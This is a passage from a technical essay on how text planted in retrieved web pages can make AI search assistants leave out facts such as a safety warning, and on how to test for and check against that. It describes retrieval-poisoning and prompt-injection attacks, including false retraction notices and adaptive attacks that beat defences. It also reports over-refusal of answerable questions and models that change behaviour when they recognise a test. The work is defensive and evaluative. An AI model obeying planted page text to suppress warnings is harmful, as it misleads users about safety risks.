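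Suppose the assistant changes "X improves sleep" in the supplement answer to "a small trial found that X improves sleep, but a larger trial found no benefit". If the software keeps the sentence whole, only the claim about side effects is still in dispute, and CS-C falls from 0.50 to 0.25. If the software splits the sentence in two, and the judge labels each page by which finding it supports, both halves are in dispute. CS-C then rises to 3/5, or 0.60, and CS-R to about 0.27, so the answer that reports the disagreement scores worse than the misleading original.

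*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured disclosure more directly, using a judge model to decide whether each answer recognised the conflict in its sources. Over 309 cases from fields such as law, medicine and finance, recognition ranged from 18.5% for GPT-4.1 to 44.3% for DeepSeek-R1. All 13 models did significantly better when the instructions covered conflicts, for example by requiring the model to cite both reports when two disagree. The cases with such instructions used different questions from those without, so the instructions may not explain the whole gain. Most of these models are also old by now. Still, the improvement in every model suggests that asking for disclosure helps, and that ConflictScore may have missed some of the benefit.

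### An answer that avoids the subject scores zero

Like citation recall and groundedness, both ConflictScore formulas count only the claims in the answer. The assistant might tell the user only the dose of X and that X needs no prescription. No page contradicts either claim, so CS-C and CS-R are both 0, the best possible result, even though the user has learned nothing about sleep or bleeding.

Smaller omissions also improve the score. Deleting "side effects are mild" from the misleading answer lowers CS-C from 0.50 to 0.33 and removes the only claim that would have led a reviewer to the regulator's page. Adding four undisputed facts about the packaging instead lowers CS-C to 0.25. Planted text that makes the assistant avoid a disputed subject would therefore improve the score.

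So this check can't replace a fact list, but a tester can combine the two by applying the page-by-page labels to the listed facts instead of the answer's claims. The larger trial's result is on the list whether or not the assistant reports it, and three pages disagree with it. The tester then knows to check whether the answer mentions the dispute.

### Why the sources disagree

Reporting every disagreement as a debate would also be a mistake. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, collected 458 search questions with their results and had experts label why the sources differed, if they did. For each kind of conflict, they also defined what a good answer does:

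| Why sources differ | Example | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Some are outdated | How many people have visited the International Space Station? | Gives the latest figure, and may mention older ones as older |
| The question is ambiguous | Who has the biggest airport? | Gives the largest by area and the busiest by passengers, without presenting a debate |
| Opinions or research results differ | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | States that sources disagree and summarises each side neutrally |
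| A source is wrong | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignores the wrong source and answers directly |

In the last example, one page gave the final episode's date as the season's release date. An answer that reported both that date and the correct one failed the test.

The supplement question contains two kinds of conflict. Two trials reached different results on sleep, so a good answer describes both. A regulator contradicts the maker's assurance about bleeding, and the maker has no authority over the matter. Cattan and colleagues give each question a single label, which could fit only one of these conflicts, so an assistant would need to label each disputed claim separately.

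Planted text can also cause a model to misclassify a conflict between sources. The maker's false retraction notice makes a dispute between two trials look like a case of outdated information, for which the recommended behaviour is to prefer the newer source. An assistant could therefore drop the larger trial while following that rule correctly.

Models do worst on questions where the sources hold differing opinions. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode behaved as expected on 36% of these questions, compared with 74% to 83% for the other kinds. When it failed, it gave only one viewpoint or strongly favoured one. The rate rose to 73% when Cattan and colleagues had the model name the kind of conflict before answering, and to 88% when they told it the correct kind. On questions without any conflict, naming the kind first lowered the rate slightly, from 78% to 75%.

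Newer models still often misidentify the kind of conflict. In October 2026, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on 406 of the same questions, and it chose the right label for 70.0% (*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*). The original set has only five questions with a false source, so they made 96 more by taking questions on which the sources agreed and rewriting one page for each to give a wrong answer. Gemini identified a false source in 52% of these cases and reported no conflict in 28%.

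The benefit to the answers was also smaller than in the original study, and it depended on the judge model. With one judge, answers behaved as expected 87.9% of the time without a label for the kind of conflict and 91.6% of the time with a label predicted by Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a second judge, the figures were 91.1% and 89.7%, a difference that chance could explain. Correct labels clearly improved the results with both judges, but the evidence that predicted labels help is mixed.

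### False balance

If assistants must disclose disagreement, the maker has another way to weaken the bleeding warning: it can create a dispute by denying the risk on its page. When the assistant then reports that X raises the risk of bleeding, ConflictScore finds one page for the claim and one against, as it would if two regulators disagreed. Disclosing this dispute could create false balance. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one, and notes that it often comes from a journalist's wish to be fair.

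On a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, Liu and colleagues showed models the conflicts that their score had detected and had them answer again. This mostly helped. Where the score had found a conflict, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 74% of its wrong answers and changed 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their score treats all documents equally. In one example, a model had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum, but not chewing it. After the feedback, it changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages stated that chewing was illegal too.

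An assistant could address this objection by weighing its sources' quality and independence before it reports a dispute. Models already do some of this. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional people and places, with each fact attributed to a fictional source. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. But repeating the less credible source's information could reverse the preference. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

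Those sources had clear labels. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models relied mainly on a page's relevance to the question and largely ignored signs of credibility, such as who published it.

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) assesses independence by having a judge model group sources by "evidence root", meaning the interview, experiment or dataset behind them. Ten outlets that repeat one company statement count once. For supplement X, the news report shares a root with the small trial. If the maker's claim about sleep also rests on that trial, all three favourable pages share one root. The evidence on sleep then counts as one root for and one against, instead of three sources for and one against. This count doesn't reflect the larger size of the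 unfavourable trial.

Counting roots doesn't settle the bleeding question, because each side has one, so the result depends on how much weight source quality gets. *MIRAGE* (2026) scores a claim by adding log(1 + n), where n is the number of independent supporters, to half of a trust weight between 0.20 and 0.90, plus a small term for search rank. Leaving rank aside, a warning from one regulator with the highest trust scores 0.69 + 0.45 = 1.14. An assurance from two unrelated shops with the lowest trust scores higher, at 1.10 + 0.10 = 1.20. The formula is meant to let agreement outweigh trust, which makes sense for many factual questions but not for a lone safety warning.

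Some health questions have a right answer even though web pages disagree about them. In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) gave models 920 cases, each pairing a yes-or-no question of this kind with one correct and one incorrect document. GPT-4o was right 94.5% of the time when the correct document came first and 81.1% when the incorrect one did. Even this old model could usually tell which document to believe, so its answer would often have been more useful than just saying that the sources disagreed. But putting the incorrect document first, an irrelevant change, lowered its accuracy by 13 points.

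False balance is a risk, but audits have found that one-sided answers are very common. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested AI search and research products on debate questions, counting an answer as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against. By this lenient standard, 54.7% of answers from GPT-5's deep research mode and 94.8% from Copilot's were one-sided, though the products have changed since. An assistant can reduce both risks by naming who disagrees. For example, "The regulator warns of bleeding, and the manufacturer disputes this" discloses the conflict without presenting the two as equals.

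### Answering, explaining or abstaining

Some systems decide how to handle conflicting sources before they write the answer. *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) presents one that chooses whether to answer directly, explain the disagreement or decline to give a definite answer.

A small model reads each passage and scores how strongly it supports each candidate answer. Software converts the scores into beliefs between 0 and 1, with whatever is left over counting as ignorance. It then combines the passages one at a time. Conflict between two passages is the sum of the products of their beliefs in different answers, and total uncertainty is

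U = shared ignorance + 0.6 × conflict

The system answers directly if the final U is below 0.35, explains the disagreement if it is between 0.35 and 0.65, and abstains if it is above 0.65.

Suppose the maker's page supports a belief of 0.8 that X is safe with blood thinners, and the regulator's page supports a belief of 0.8 that it isn't. Each leaves 0.2 as ignorance. Conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and shared ignorance is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so U is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64, or about 0.42. At that value, the system correctly explains the disagreement.

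Suppose the search also returns a shop's page that calls X safe, again with a belief of 0.8. If the software combines this page last, the paper's formulas give a U of about 0.22, and the system answers directly that X is safe. If the regulator's page comes last, U is about 0.47 and the system explains the disagreement. One extra page can therefore stop the system from reporting the disagreement, depending on the order of the search results. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the system treats all sources as equally reliable.

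They tested it on questions with ambiguous or contradictory evidence, against plain RAG and two systems that assess the retrieved passages before relying on them:

| System | Answers with an unsupported or contradicted claim | Conflicts explained | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 68.4% | 12.1% | 5.2% |
| Self-RAG | 52.1% | 28.4% | 18.4% |
| Corrective RAG | 45.3% | 35.2% | 25.1% |
| EvidentialRAG | 34.8% | 51.2% | 39.2% |

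EvidentialRAG abstained most often, but on questions without conflicts it abstained 5.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Corrective RAG. Abstaining more didn't reliably reduce errors. When Hossain and colleagues lowered both thresholds, abstentions rose to 48.5% and answers with bad claims rose to 38.2%. All the systems used Llama 3 models, which are now old.

For the question about blood thinners, abstaining would be nearly as bad as suppression, because a user who reads only that the evidence is insufficient still doesn't know that a regulator has warned of bleeding. A health assistant should therefore report any safety warning it has found, even when it declines to give a verdict.

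*ConflictRAG* (2026) tries to resolve conflicts instead. It detects and classifies them, scores the sources' credibility, and then writes the answer. Its F1 score for detecting conflicts was 88.7%, and its answers were correct 5.3% to 6.1% more often than those of the best competing system. Correctness is a suitable measure when one source is right, but it doesn't show whether an answer describes an open dispute between two trials.

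A classifier can also detect disagreement from the internal values of the model that writes the answer. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal values of 16 open models, taken just before they began to write, to tell whether five documents contained one answer, no answer or conflicting answers. Its accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across the models, compared with 0.33 for guessing. When the researchers used prompts instead, most of the models scored close to chance, though gpt-oss-20b did as well with the best prompt as with the classifier. With prompts, small models tended to answer every question, while larger ones often refused questions they could have answered.

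A developer needs access to the model's internal values to use this method, which rules out many commercial services. The conflicts were also artificial. Huq and colleagues made each one by copying a document and replacing the name that answered the question, so the two versions differed by one word. The two trials of supplement X would differ in their size, methods and wording as well as their results, and that kind of conflict might be much harder for the classifier to recognise.

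## Testing whether planted text changes what an answer omits

A tester can measure how often planted text makes answers omit facts, such as the bleeding warning for supplement X, by comparing answers written with and without the text while controlling for the page that contains it. A single answer that lacks the warning can't show whether the planted text caused the omission.

### Three versions of each question

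A sound test asks each question with three sets of sources, which experimenters call arms:

| Arm | Sources for the question about supplement X |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sources | The two trials, the news report and the regulator's warning |
| Harmless page | The same four pages plus the maker's page, without planted text |
| Planted text | The same five pages, with planted text on the maker's page |

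The ordinary arm measures how often the assistant reports the warning when the maker's page is absent. If the assistant rarely mentions it, planted text can't lower that rate much, and the developer has a completeness problem even without planted text.

The harmless-page arm shows what an extra page does by itself, which can include pushing another page out of the prompt. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), a study of attacks that make answers less useful, avoids this by raising the number of retrieved passages from five to six when it adds a hostile one. The original passages all stay in the prompt, so any damage comes from the hostile text and not from missing evidence. But an extra page also lengthens the prompt and adds claims that compete for space in the answer. If the page is the maker's honest sales copy, it might even lead the model to treat the warning as unimportant.

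The planted-text arm should differ from the harmless-page arm only in the planted text, so the harmless page should ideally have neutral text of the same length in the same place. Paeng ran a similar control in the earbud experiment, replacing the altered document with an equally long one made from two honest Edifier reviews. Edifier's rate rose by 12 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 14 with Sonnet 4.6, differences that chance could explain, so length alone probably didn't cause the brand's fall. But the control wasn't neutral, because the extra reviews may have helped Edifier.

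A removal test deletes the maker's whole page, so it can't separate the effect of the planted text from the effect of the rest of the page.

### Fixing the contrary facts in advance

Before the first run, the tester writes down the contrary fact for each question and decides what counts as reporting it. Answers vary so much that a tester who read them first could almost always find some fact missing only from the answers produced with the planted text.

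Zhang and colleagues at Amazon, who studied agents' actions, similarly specified the harmful outcome of each case in advance. Two annotators independently reviewed 111 designs, and 90 were kept. The researchers also ran every case without planted text to confirm that an agent could complete it.

For omissions, the equivalent check is to confirm that the assistant can report the contrary fact at all. One way is to do a clean run and drop every question on which the fact is missing. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* discarded between 5 and 33 of every 100 questions because the clean answer wasn't good enough. In a test of omission, using the same clean run to choose the questions and as the baseline would introduce a bias, because some of the remaining facts would be there by luck and would often disappear in the next run, whatever the pages contained. Choosing the questions with separate runs avoids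 this bias.

Fox and colleagues found that judge models are poor at detecting omissions, so the judge should check one listed fact at a time. It should not be told which arm the answer came from. It should also record whether the answer dismisses the fact, because an answer that says the regulator has withdrawn its warning leaves the reader no safer than one that omits the warning.

### Why each version needs several runs

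*Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026), a paper on the sources AI search engines cite, points out that separating random noise from real change requires running the same query at least twice on the same occasion. Running the query twice with the harmless page shows how often facts appear in one answer but not the other by chance.

Scoring rules designed for other attacks can count random omissions as suppression. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called NTBench, which counts an attack as successful if any of three attempts produces the intended deviation and a run without the attack doesn't. This rule suits changes a model would seldom make by accident, such as moving a workshop from 10 a.m. to 11 a.m. But suppose an assistant reports a fact in 90% of runs, with or without the planted text. The chance that the fact appears in the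 attack-free run and is missing from at least one of the three attempts is 0.9 × (1 − 0.9³), or 24%, so planted text with no effect would appear to succeed 24% of the time.

Too few runs can also hide a real effect. Paeng used 50 runs per condition for the larger Claude models, which gives about a 70% chance of detecting a drop from 26% to 8%. If the runs are independent, the same number gives only about a 25% chance of detecting a drop from 85% to 75%.

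### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 200 questions, each with one contrary fact. With the harmless page, 170 answers report the fact. With the planted text, 150 do. (These numbers are invented.) Comparing the two answers to each question gives:

| | Reported with planted text | Missing with planted text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported with harmless page | 144 | 26 | 170 |
| Missing with harmless page | 6 | 24 | 30 |
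| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The reporting rate falls ten percentage points, from 85% (170/200) to 75% (150/200). Of the 170 facts reported with the harmless page, 26 (15.3%) went missing.

The ten-point drop is the net effect, the 26 facts that answers lost minus the six they gained. The 15.3% counts only losses, some of which would have happened without the planted text. If a second run with the harmless page lost eight facts and gained eight, about eight of the 26 losses could be due to chance.

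McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the whole difference. It uses only the 32 questions whose result changed, because the other 168 don't favour either arm. If the planted text had no effect, about half of the changes should go each way, or 16 losses and 16 gains. With b losses and c gains, the statistic is

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (26 − 6)² ÷ (26 + 6) = 20²/32 = 12.5

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 12.5 or more about once in 2,400 tests. A 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 4.6 to 15.4 points. If answers had instead lost 50 facts and gained 30, the drop would still be ten points, but the statistic would be only 400/80 = 5 because more answers would have changed in each direction.

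The harmless-page arm also keeps the tester from attributing the effect of adding the page to the planted text. If 176 answers report the fact when the maker's page is absent, the total drop to 150 is 13 points. Three of those points come from adding the page and ten from the planted text.

This test uses one answer per question in each arm. A tester who runs every question ten times can't enter 2,000 pairs into the formula, because repeated answers to one question don't count as separate questions. The usual solution is to average the runs for each question and then calculate the uncertainty across questions.

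### RAG-Stress

*RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest control over sources. It changes a single statement in a passage, so the clean and edited versions have nearly the same length and the same surrounding text. In its example, an institute founded in Northbridge becomes one founded in Southbridge. In a test of planted text, the harmless page should match the planted page just as closely.

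Fifteen systems answered three sets of factual questions, as well as medical exam questions in English and Chinese. Each system answered first without documents, then with the clean and edited passages under two instructions. The strict instruction was to treat the documents as the primary source of truth even if they seemed mistaken. The soft one let the system prefer its own knowledge when the documents contradicted well-known facts. The answer was also placed near the beginning, middle or end of the passage, giving twelve conditions per question.

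The main measure is the misleading rate:

misleading rate = answers that give the false alternative and not the correct answer ÷ questions the model answered correctly without documents

On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the rates averaged over the three positions were:

| System | Strict instruction | Soft instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 20% | 8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38% | 26% |
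| Search-R1, a model trained to search | 50% | 41% |

The strict instruction raised the average rate by 10.9 to 13.5 points on the three factual sets. On average, false statements near the end of the passage misled models most often. When the researchers repeated the trivia test on six systems with five random seeds, the standard deviation between seeds was at most 1.6 points, so averages can be stable even if individual answers vary.

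Reviewers judged that 88% of a sample of 1,000 edits met every requirement, such as supporting the false answer without revealing the right one.

RAG-Stress measures whether a model adopts a false answer, which provides almost no evidence about omission. The edit replaces the correct statement, so a model that repeats the false one hasn't necessarily left out anything it was shown. The answers are a word or short phrase, with no room for contrary evidence. An answer that gives neither the correct nor the false alternative doesn't raise the misleading rate, so a model that omitted the fact would appear to have resisted the false statement.

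A tester could adapt the design by editing one sentence on the maker's page, leaving the regulator's page unchanged, and checking whether the answer includes the bleeding warning.

### The synthetic web

In *The Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated four small artificial webs with thousands of linked articles and removed questions that a strong model could answer without searching. In the hostile condition, they placed one false article at the top of the results for the agent's first search. The true articles remained available, and the agent could search as often as it liked.

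There were 587 questions, each run ten times per condition:

| Model | Correct with ordinary results | Correct with the false article |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

People who tried a small sample from one of the webs scored 98% and 93%, so the questions were still answerable. The models hardly searched more when a false article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls with ordinary results and 6.61 with the false one. The models are all old, and they had no instructions to compare sources.

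Treating answers from repeated runs as independent can understate the margin of error. For GPT-5's 65.1%, Shah and Ozgur found a margin of about 1.2 points when they treated all 5,870 answers as independent, but 3.0 points when they first averaged the answers within each web and run. Even the larger margin may be too narrow for predicting results elsewhere, because the 40 averages came from only four webs.

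This experiment comes closer to testing suppression than RAG-Stress does, because the correct answer was available and the agents usually failed to give it. But accuracy was scored only on the final answer, so the figures don't distinguish between adopting the false claim, giving some other wrong answer and declining to answer. In one case, o1 replied that the data were incomplete, although several articles contained the information. The figures also don't show whether an agent had read a true article before leaving its content out.

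The experiment also had no control arm with a harmless page. Even an honest article placed at the top of the results might have pushed a useful one further down, and a control arm would have shown how much that mattered. This displacement seems very unlikely to explain most of the 47-point drop.

A test that counts only how often a system adopts a planted false answer can miss nearly all of the damage, because accuracy can fall sharply even when adoption is rare. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, where they attacked search agents with forged documents. On one set of questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 88% right with no attack. Under the strongest attack it got 9% right, but it adopted the false answer only 6% of the time.

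### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have run the full suppression test, which uses all three arms, fixes the contrary facts in advance and counts how many disappear from the answer. Researchers have mostly measured what planted text adds to an answer. *FORGE* (2026), for example, scores attacks on research agents by the extent to which the planted claims appear in the report. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, sorts them by whether they target accuracy, fairness or privacy, and has no separate category for suppression.

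Two experiments come close to measuring omission. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), a model reviewed 1,441 scientific papers with and without planted text that asked for a positive review with no negatives. The average rating rose by about 0.35, to 7.21, but the mix of topics among the listed weaknesses hardly changed. That suggests the model kept criticising the papers. It doesn't rule out omission, because if each review lost one weakness at random, the overall mix of topics would stay much the same. Checking each review against a list of the paper's known weaknesses would have settled the question.

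Some attacks in NTBench are meant to make an answer omit information. In one, the correct answer names two hormones, and the attacker wants the answer to name only one. In another, the attacker wants a summary of an illness to list only its severe symptom. Gong and colleagues check for the specific deviation the attacker wants, so they can detect such omissions, but their overall success rates count omissions and altered facts together.

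Paeng's earbud experiment has the closest set of controls, but it tracks a brand and not a contrary fact.

### Fixed attacks overstate protection

A fixed set of planted texts shows only how an assistant handles those texts, but an attacker can revise a text after it fails. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) automated this revision for attacks on agents that use tools, telling an attacking model only whether each attempt had worked. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, one filter stopped every fixed attack, but 28% of adapted attacks succeeded. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had looked strong on fixed tests.

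In the GPT-4o-mini test by Ma and colleagues, five defences nearly stopped the fixed attacks, but adapted attacks got through four of them. The fifth, Progent, controls tool calls, so it wouldn't help much against suppression, because an assistant can leave out a warning without calling a tool.

Adaptive attacks don't always do more damage than fixed ones. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, where the defending agent also learned about earlier attacks, GLM-5.1 answered 79% of one set of questions correctly after three rounds, compared with 66% under a fixed attack. Testers should therefore report results for both kinds of attack.

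An unsuccessful search for stronger attacks doesn't prove safety either. *RAISED* (2026) tested its defence for agents with an adaptive attack, but the search never received a signal that would help it improve. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

The attacker's aim matters as much as the wording. Gong and colleagues gave Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist planted instructions, three attempts per task. Attacks with standard aims, mostly unrelated to the task, succeeded on 3.2% of tasks, while those aiming for a plausible but incorrect answer succeeded on 36.7%. A suppression test that used only commands to ignore a source could underestimate a model's vulnerability by as much, so it should also include false reasons for leaving the source out, such as a retraction notice or a claim that a trial used the wrong dose.

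### Test pages and real pages

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) points out that inserting a page directly into the prompt shows what happens after retrieval, but not whether a search would find the page. If planted text suppresses a warning in 10% of answers when it reaches the model, and it reaches the model for half of users, it affects about 5% of answers overall. Fixed pages also prevent the assistant from searching again, so they can't show whether planted text changes its later queries. A frozen collection that the assistant can search, like the one Shah and Ozgur built, can test both whether a search finds the page and whether the planted text changes later queries.

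Shah and Ozgur warn that artificial pages may have more uniform prose than the live web. Using an invented product also prevents the model from answering from memory. With a real medicine, a model might report a well-known risk from memory even after planted text had made it ignore the regulator's page. Tests on invented products may therefore overstate how much planted text suppresses familiar warnings, but they suit new products, about which the model has learned nothing.

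Results may not transfer even between versions of an assistant that seem the same. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes two runs that used the same model, questions and search plugin, and nearly identical prompts, but cited noticeably different mixes of Icelandic news outlets. A developer should test the assistant as users receive it, and test again after changing the search tool or the prompt.

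### When the model recognises a test

Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists made-up websites among the clues. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls such detection the blind spot of any test of behaviour, and notes that an outside evaluator once declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

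The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which it had little effect and others in which it made models refuse more or act covertly less often. Models may also rarely recognise a test when the clues arrive through a tool, as retrieved pages do. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), a judge flagged signs of test awareness in the written reasoning in fewer than 5% of such cases for each of 15 models, though a model could recognise a test without writing that down.

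If the invented supplement makes the model more cautious by the same amount in every arm, comparing arms cancels out the effect. But the planted text appears in only one arm and may itself reveal the test. The model might then report the bleeding warning more carefully than it would for a real user, making the measured drop too small. The tester can look for this by comparing how often the model mentions a test in each arm, and by repeating part of the experiment with real pages copied into a private collection.

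## Deciding what the user is shown

A developer can use a paired test to measure how often planted text removes facts from answers. A live assistant has only one answer and no clean copy of the sources to compare it with. Within seconds, it has to show that answer, change it, add a warning or refuse.

### The order of the checks

The checks can run in this order:

| Step | Run by | If the check fails |
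|---|---|---|
| 1. Resolve each citation | Code | Repair the link, or cite another retrieved page that supports the claim |
| 2. Check that the cited passage supports the claim | Code, then a judge model | Cite a better source, or narrow or delete the claim |
| 3. List the facts in the sources | A model, one page at a time | Warn the user which pages the system failed to read |
| 4. Check each fact against the answer | A judge model | Rewrite the answer with the missing fact and its source |
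| 5. Check for conflict between sources | A judge model, one claim and one page at a time | Rewrite the answer to say who disagrees |

The steps that can delete text come before the check for missing facts. If step 2 deletes a correct bleeding warning for citing the wrong page, step 4 then detects that it is missing. If step 4 ran first, the answer would pass and then lose its warning. For the same reason, a rewritten answer should go through the checks again.

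Step 3 doesn't use the answer, so it can run while the assistant is still writing. It then adds to the cost but barely lengthens the wait.

When a vital fact is missing, the software can send the writing model that fact and the name of its source, and request a new draft. If the fact is still missing, ordinary code can add a sentence that quotes the regulator's page and links to it. The list of facts may also contain the maker's false retraction notice, so a sensible limit is to add facts automatically only from a source with authority over the matter, such as a regulator on safety.

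Developers need to test the instructions for a rewrite too. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added general-purpose rules to the prompts of two small models. With one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, answers that met the citation and content requirements fell from 26 of 30 to 9. An instruction meant to prevent omissions could break the citations in the same way.

Refusing to answer makes sense mainly when the retrieved pages don't answer the question at all, and seldom when the answer merely omits something.

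### What the checks cost

Commey estimates that grading a thousand outputs costs about one cent with an exact-match program, $10 to $50 with a judge model, and more than $1,000 with human graders. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that verify references, finds a similar gap for step 1. Rule-based tools cost a fraction of a cent per reference, and a single call to a language model costs about a hundred times as much. Running the model as an agent costs two to five times as much as a single call, without a matching gain in accuracy.

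For step 2, a slower method isn't always better. *RAGScope* (2026) compares several ways to spot answers with unsupported content. Two measures of word overlap took 0.7 and 3.6 milliseconds per answer on an ordinary processor, while two small models trained to check support took 146 and 223. Given one faulty answer and one sound one, the overlap measures ranked the faulty answer as more suspect 78% and 79% of the time, compared with 56% and 66% for the models. According to the paper, such models might do better if the answer were first split into claims. Word overlap can't detect a missing "not", so it is best used as a first filter to select answers for a slower judge to read.

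Shortening the source to save time is riskier. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a support checker built for a live system that reads documents of up to 32,000 tokens. The checker caught substantially more unsupported answers when it read the whole document than a truncated version.

Steps 3 and 4 cost more. The pipeline that Fox and colleagues built for clinical notes costs $0.45 per note. Listing the facts accounts for 19% of that, and auditing them and grading their severity accounts for 71%, which leaves about five cents for checking the note itself. The audited list depends only on the sources, so a system can reuse it for a second draft or for another user with the same question. In the benchmark, where several notes shared a transcript, reuse lowered the cost to $0.14 per note.

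In step 5, comparing the four claims about supplement X with five pages takes 20 model calls, and comparing the six listed facts with the same pages takes 30.

At these prices, a service that writes a million answers a day would pay $450,000 a day for the full clinical pipeline, or $46,000 for the single-call method that Fox and colleagues also tested. Most services would have to reserve such checks for subjects where an omission can do serious harm, such as medicine.

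Some evidence suggests that effort is better spent on checking the draft than on improving search. In *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, Chong (2026) tested every combination of three retrieval features and a post-draft completeness check. Answers scored 4.31 out of 5 with the completeness check alone and 4.11 with all three retrieval features but no check. The best combination took about twice as long as the basic system. The test used 24 questions about five public documents, none of which contained planted text.

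### CiteGuard-RAG

In September 2026, Barua, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *CiteGuard-RAG*, described a system that accepts, regenerates or refuses each answer. Despite its name, it is unrelated to the CiteGuard of Choi and colleagues. It works as follows:

1. A search passes up to four passages to the model. If they don't contain enough evidence, the system refuses.
2. The model writes a draft with citations to the numbered passages. The user doesn't see this draft.
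3. Software checks every sentence. The citation must point to a retrieved passage. The sentence must also share at least 10% of its words with that passage, or score at least 0.40 when the software compares their vectors for similarity of meaning.
4. If the draft passes, the user receives it. If it fails, the model gets one chance to rewrite it, with the results of the check in its prompt.
5. If the second draft fails too, the user receives a standard message that the document doesn't contain enough information.

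Barua and colleagues tested the system on 400 questions about three kinds of document:

| | Housing law | Privacy policies | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| Citations point to a retrieved passage | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Answers correct | 98.3% | 68.5% | 54.0% |
| Answerable questions refused | 1.8% | 18.7% | 56.0% |
| Unanswerable questions answered | 3.6% | 23.5% | 8.0% |

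The system did well on housing law, the subject its developers had tuned it for. On contracts, it refused more than half of the answerable questions, even though the search had found the relevant text. In those cases, the standard message wrongly told users that the document didn't contain the information. A refusal should give the real reason, for example that the system found relevant text but couldn't confirm its answer.

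The support check is very loose. A sentence of ten different words passes if one of them appears in the cited passage. "X is safe with blood thinners" would pass with a citation to a regulator's page that says the opposite. Barua and colleagues acknowledge that similarity thresholds miss some kinds of support, and suggest replacing them with entailment models.

They credit the sentence checks with most of the system's reliability. With the checks switched off, the share of correct, grounded answers on housing law fell from 98.3% to 8.7%. But with the checks on, the system regenerated only 0.9% of answers, so nearly all first drafts must have been acceptable already. Switching off the checks presumably also changed something else, such as the prompt or the scoring.

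CiteGuard-RAG has no completeness or conflict check. It would accept the misleading answer about supplement X on the first attempt, because every sentence cites a retrieved page and shares some of its wording. If a draft fails because a warning is badly cited, the model could even pass the check by leaving the warning out of the rewrite.

### Limiting what one page can change

Text planted in a page can influence the judge model as well as the assistant if both read that page. Three design choices limit the damage.

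First, each call to the judge should contain as little as possible. A support check needs only one claim and the passage cited for it. A completeness check needs only one fact and the answer, with no page. The fact came from a page, so its wording could still carry planted text, but a length limit such as AutoNuggetizer's 12 words leaves little room for it. Separate calls need not be slow. Shen and colleagues tested a method that answers from each page separately. With ten pages and a small model, they report a median time of 0.61 seconds per question, compared with 0.17 seconds for plain RAG. They suggest using an even smaller model for the separate answers.

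Second, the judge should choose from a fixed set of verdicts, such as "present", "partly present" and "absent", and the software should reject any other output. Planted text might still produce a wrong verdict, but it couldn't add a sentence to the answer or pass an instruction to the next step. Fixed verdicts also preserve detail that an overall score loses. When Fox and colleagues gave a judge the full list of facts but asked for one score per note, the judge used only four different scores for 198 notes.

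Third, code should replace a model wherever possible, because code doesn't follow instructions in the text it processes. Code can match quotations, join fact lists, apply thresholds and choose which message to display. *EvidenT* (2026) describes a system for company documents that partly works this way. A model extracts relevant passages, code matches them to the original text and filters them, and a second model call writes the answer from what remains. This takes about 12 seconds per question, compared with 10 for an ordinary system. But the first call still reads the documents together, so text planted in one could make the model skip a passage in another. Extracting from each document separately would prevent this.

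### How often a flag is right

A check can have a low false-alarm rate and still be wrong in most of its flags, because sound answers usually far outnumber faulty ones. Suppose that 10 in every 100 answers hide a vital fact. The two methods that Fox and colleagues tested on clinical notes would then produce these results for every 1,000 answers:

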